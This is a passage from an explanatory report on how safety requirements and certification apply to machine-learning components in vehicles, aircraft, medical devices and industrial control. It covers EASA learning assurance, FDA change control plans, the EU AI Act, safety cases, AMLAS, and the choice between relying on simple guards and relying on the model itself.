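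Engineers have to turn a safety requirement for the car into requirements for the model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what they should draw on. For example, a car must stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out, so the model has to recognise the arm. The engineers would define the inputs the model has to handle, perhaps buses up to 80 metres away, by day or at dusk, in dry weather or rain. They would list properties it needs, such as giving the same answer when the lens is dirty. They would add weaknesses found by analysis or in service, such as that a parked van often hides the arm. They might then require the model to detect the arm in 99.9 per cent of such encounters.

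Whether a 99.9 per cent detection rate is good enough depends on the rest of the car. If a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses a week, the model will miss about ten. Other components may catch some of these, but they probably use the same cameras and so may miss the same buses. The specification can require engineers to write down their reasoning, but they still have to judge how many misses are tolerable.

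The division between documents also needs care. Waymo's faulty 2025 release could recognise a school bus and still drive on, because it calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus. A perfect score for the bus detector would not have revealed this fault, so engineers have to return to the whole vehicle after assessing the model. ISO may also reorganise the specification, since ISO/IEC/ITU's *New work items* (2026) lists February proposals for separate parts on definitions and general requirements.

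### Aviation

In conventional aircraft software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they reach the code, then check that every piece of code serves a requirement. They can't do this with a neural network, because its millions of parameters don't individually correspond to requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with what it calls learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency wants developers to show that their data are correct and representative, that the learning process was sound, and that the model will perform adequately on data it was not trained on. EASA considers the last the main challenge.

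A network that finds the runway in a camera picture shows why representative data matter. Suppose it makes errors in 0.1 per cent of daytime pictures and 2 per cent of pictures taken at dusk. If only 2 per cent of the test pictures show dusk, the measured error rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 2% ≈ 0.14 per cent.

If a fifth of real landings happen at dusk, the true rate is

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48 per cent,

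which is more than three times as high. An inspector could find this mistake by comparing the test data with flight schedules, without understanding anything inside the network. The same inspector would probably miss a condition that nobody had recorded, such as a particular pattern of frost on the lens.

The aviation industry is writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that manufacturers are expected to use to comply with EASA's rules. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's process as W-shaped. The first V covers designing and validating the model. The second covers putting the model on the aircraft's hardware and verifying it there. This second verification is necessary because developers often compress a network to fit a small computer, which can change its answers. The standard was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for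 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

Aviation normally approves software in fixed stages, each with its own documents, whereas machine-learning developers repeatedly collect data and retrain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a survey that called this mismatch a central obstacle to using AI in aircraft, and a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proofs, runtime monitors and restrictions on the system's structure each met only some of the objectives.

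EASA classifies an AI system by the role it leaves to people. This table adds illustrative examples to the four levels that EASA (2026) describes in a summary for a conference of aviation authorities.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts recorded engine data |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or decide | Suggests a radio frequency |
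| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Steers along a taxiway while a pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Flies a cargo drone with nobody supervising |

The possible effect on safety is a separate criterion, and needs to be, because a level 1 system that recommends a runway can contribute to a serious accident if a tired pilot accepts the wrong one. EASA accepts that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and wants evidence that the person can realistically do the job in both normal and abnormal conditions.

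Authorities have begun setting requirements before the full rules are finished. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) reports that the agency had received a proposal to put a neural network in an aircraft system. The agency issued a special condition, a set of extra requirements for a novel design, because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability and ethics. The condition requires applicants to meet every relevant objective in EASA's AI guidance.

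On 10 November 2025, EASA published a more general proposal, NPA 2025-07, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It would create one framework for trustworthy AI in all areas of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA intends to start by limiting how critical a function AI may perform, and won't allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain it separately, then introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change. The test results would therefore still apply to the model in the aircraft, because it wouldn't have changed since it passed.

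The general framework still has to be connected to the rules for each part of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would do this in 2026, but as of September 2026 EASA's list of its recent AI work did not include one. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its guidance, which adds level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the reactor's controller (EASA, 2026). The consultation on this issue closed on 12 August.

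EASA would treat design tools more leniently. If engineers fully and independently check a tool's output, the tool itself may need no approval. This approach suits the evolved braking program, provided the check doesn't use the same flawed simulator.

### Medicine

A medical device that uses machine learning may need frequent updates, for example when hospitals buy new scanners. In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance instead, as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA completed its guidance on these plans two years later.

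In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it twice a year on scans from new machines, and to release the new version only if it detects at least 90 per cent of strokes on every make of scanner and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If an update fails, hospitals keep the old version. A change outside the plan, such as using the program to look for tumours, needs a new application.

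Small losses can add up if the plan compares each version only with the one before. If each update is allowed to lose 1 percentage point, because the test can't reliably detect a smaller loss, five updates can lower the detection rate from 90 to 85 per cent even though each one passed. Feng, Emerson and Simon called this "bio-creep" in a study of approval policies for medical software. Comparing every version with the original largely prevents it. The manufacturer also needs fresh test scans, because repeatedly choosing models using the same scans favours models that happen to do well on those scans.

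Two studies from 2025 counted recalls of AI-enabled medical devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lee, Patel and colleagues, covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It reports 182 recalls, involving 60 devices, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lin, Jain and colleagues, covers 691 devices and reports 113 recalls, involving 40 devices. In both studies about 6 per cent of devices were recalled, but the studies cover many of the same devices, so one result does little to confirm the other.

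These figures are a poor measure of how often learned components fail. Some of the devices are complete scanners with AI as one feature among many, and a recall may concern a cable or a screen. The count also excludes unnoticed errors, and an overlooked tumour can look exactly like a correct negative result. The early timing of the recalls is more informative because it suggests that hospital use quickly exposed problems that the evidence before authorisation had not.

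### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act applies across industries. For systems it classes as high-risk, it requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic records, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and security. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for some systems and 2 August 2027 for others, according to a document from the Council of the EU. An amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

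The Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, so it can miss harm that a system causes by achieving that purpose too well. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the electricity supply. The program that charges a million home batteries could cause a blackout, but it would probably not count as a safety component because it is meant to lower bills.

### Building a safety case

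The standards and laws so far mostly list the evidence developers must produce. A safety case also has to explain why that evidence is enough. It begins with a claim about a system in a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. Whoever writes the case should then look for doubts that could defeat the argument.

The reactor's engineers might claim that, with the learned controller running, the tank will overheat less than once in 1,000 years.

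| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown has to act at most 10 times a year | It acted 4 times in the first year | The controller may run hotter after retraining |
| Both channels fail together at most 5 times in 100,000 | Test records, and an estimate that 5 per cent of failures have shared causes | One technician may have calibrated both thermometers |
| The learned controller can't disable the shutdown | Separate wiring and power, which an inspector has checked | Someone may connect the two during maintenance |
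| If the shutdown acts, the tank stays safe | A calculation of the heat released after the inflow stops | Too much raw material may already be in the tank |

The argument combines the first two claims:

10 × 0.00005 = 0.0005 failures a year,

or one in 2,000 years, which is half the permitted rate. The limit of 10 is reasonable on the evidence. If the true average were above about 9 a year, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing only 4. This assumes that next year resembles the last, however, and all 4 may have come in one warm week in August.

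The engineers can address that doubt by adding a rule that the conventional controller takes over for the rest of the year once the shutdown has acted 10 times. The safety case then no longer relies on a prediction about the learned controller. The doubt about the thermometers needs further work, because the margin disappears if 10 per cent of failures have shared causes instead of 5 per cent.

The doubt in the last row could invalidate the whole safety case, because the shutdown can't remove unreacted material that has already built up. The tank could burst even if both channels worked perfectly, so calculating their reliability would not show that the tank is safe. The engineers might add a device that blocks the inflow whenever the tank is too cool to use up the material, but they would then need evidence for that device too.

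In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat the safety case as the last of eight steps in engineering a critical system. They consider the safety case, hazard analysis and the checking of safety requirements the most important and failure-prone steps. They want the case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no remaining doubt could reasonably change the decision.

A safety case can also give false confidence, because the people who write it usually know which conclusion their employer needs. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. It also found that the work had suffered because people generally believed the Nimrod was safe anyway after decades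 of flying.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, is meant to prevent this. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment, and measurements in service that test the case's claims, which for the reactor would include the number of shutdowns. It also lists many hazards and mistakes that developers must consider. But it is voluntary in the United States and sets no general figure for how safe a vehicle must be. Even a careless developer can produce a case in the right format, so a lot depends on the assessor.

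### Trusting the guard or the model

The reactor's safety case relies very little on the learned controller performing well. It relies mainly on simpler guards, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby call the "dependability" perspective. In their contrasting "trustworthiness" perspective, developers try to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. They see these as ends of a spectrum, and a design's place on it depends on how much of the safety argument relies on the learned part.

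The idea is older than machine learning. Engineers have long had to use commercial software whose quality they couldn't check, and they handled it similarly, by limiting how it could affect the rest of the system.

A guard can greatly reduce the testing a model needs. Suppose a system may fail dangerously in at most one situation in a million. Without a guard, the rule of three requires 3 million test situations without a failure. If a guard catches all but one in 10,000 of the model's dangerous errors, the model may fail in one situation in 100, and 300 test situations without a failure are enough. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the guard works equally well in situations where the model tends to fail, which is doubtful when both depend on the same camera.

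The best-known method for building confidence in the model is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes its six stages, which for the school-bus detector would look roughly like this.

| Stage | Evidence for the stop-arm detector |
|---|---|
| Define the scope | What the car needs from the detector, and what happens if it is wrong |
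| Set requirements for the model | The permitted miss rate, and the distances and weather it must handle |
| Manage the data | Pictures that cover those conditions and have correct labels |
| Train the model | Reasons for choosing this type of model and these settings |
| Verify the model | Results on pictures that its developers never used |
| Deploy the model | Tests in the car, and checks for conditions outside the scope |

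Each stage of AMLAS comes with a pattern for the matching part of the safety case. AMLAS starts from the hazards of the whole system, so it avoids the common mistake in AI evaluation of reporting an accuracy figure without establishing what accuracy the job requires. Its weakness is the evidence available at the verification stage, because a model can score well on tests and still have the kinds of fault found in the underspecification and KataGo experiments. A good AMLAS case may justify a claim of one error in 1,000, but it is hard to see how it could justify a claim of one in a billion.

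Bloomfield and Rushby say that work in the trustworthiness tradition often fails to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed. They accept that their own approach is also incomplete, because a guard that keeps a self-driving car away from other vehicles will probably need a learned component to perceive them. They would then put simpler guards around that guard, use different kinds of sensor, and divide the operational design domain into much smaller "micro-ODDs" so that each perception task is easier to check.

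The dependability approach is clearly better for the reactor, which has a simple guard. The stop-arm detector has no such guard, so its developers need something like AMLAS and should accept a more modest claim. They can still make the car less dependent on the detector, for example by having the car slow down near any large yellow vehicle.

### Whether AI needs its own rules

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (December 2025), the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, demand that AI meet the same standard as any other aircraft system. They say the label "AI" should not mean that "a lower level of scrutiny or understanding" is possible or required, and the ECA made the same point about control to Halldale. They consider "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can trace, unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance.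 They also want AI to offer pilots options rather than a fixed outcome, and pilots to be able to override any automation that relies on AI.

EASA and the pilots agree that AI must not lower the level of safety, but they disagree, mainly about evidence. Applied strictly, the pilots' rule would exclude most neural networks from safety-related work, because nobody can trace their decisions the way engineers trace ordinary code. EASA would accept evidence about the data and the learning process in place of some of that tracing, and has promised to open the black box only "as much as practicable".

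The pilots have a strong argument about what happens after an accident. When a conventional system fails, investigators can usually find the faulty part or line of code, and the manufacturer can show that it has removed the cause. If a neural network misreads a runway, its developers can retrain it on similar images, but they can't easily show that they have removed the cause. Waymo's repeated fixes to how its cars handle school buses and construction zones suggest how long it can take to correct a fault even with good records, although not all of those faults were in learned components.

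On the other side, tracing every line of code doesn't prevent the errors that cause most trouble in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to the requirements themselves, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. This part of the work is much the same with or without AI, which supports Kroll and colleagues' view that safety need not start from scratch. But the record also shows how much aviation relies on checking code against requirements. That step has worked extremely well, and it is one of the two that Bloomfield and Rushby say learned components make difficult. (The other is writing the specification of how the system works.)

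AI arguably needs the same safety targets as other technology but some different evidence. EASA's 2022 special condition fits this view, since it kept the agency's ordinary software standards as reference material and added objectives for what they didn't cover. Existing rules also permit AI wherever a conventional guard is enough, as in the reactor.

This compromise works less well for creative systems. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges for learned components. That is a sensible aim for a network that finds runways, because engineers know what it should find, but it is harder to apply to a creative system, whose developers must separate harmful surprises from helpful ones. Developers of a program that designs molecules would need a requirement that defines harm without listing every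 dangerous molecule, and none of these standards supplies one.
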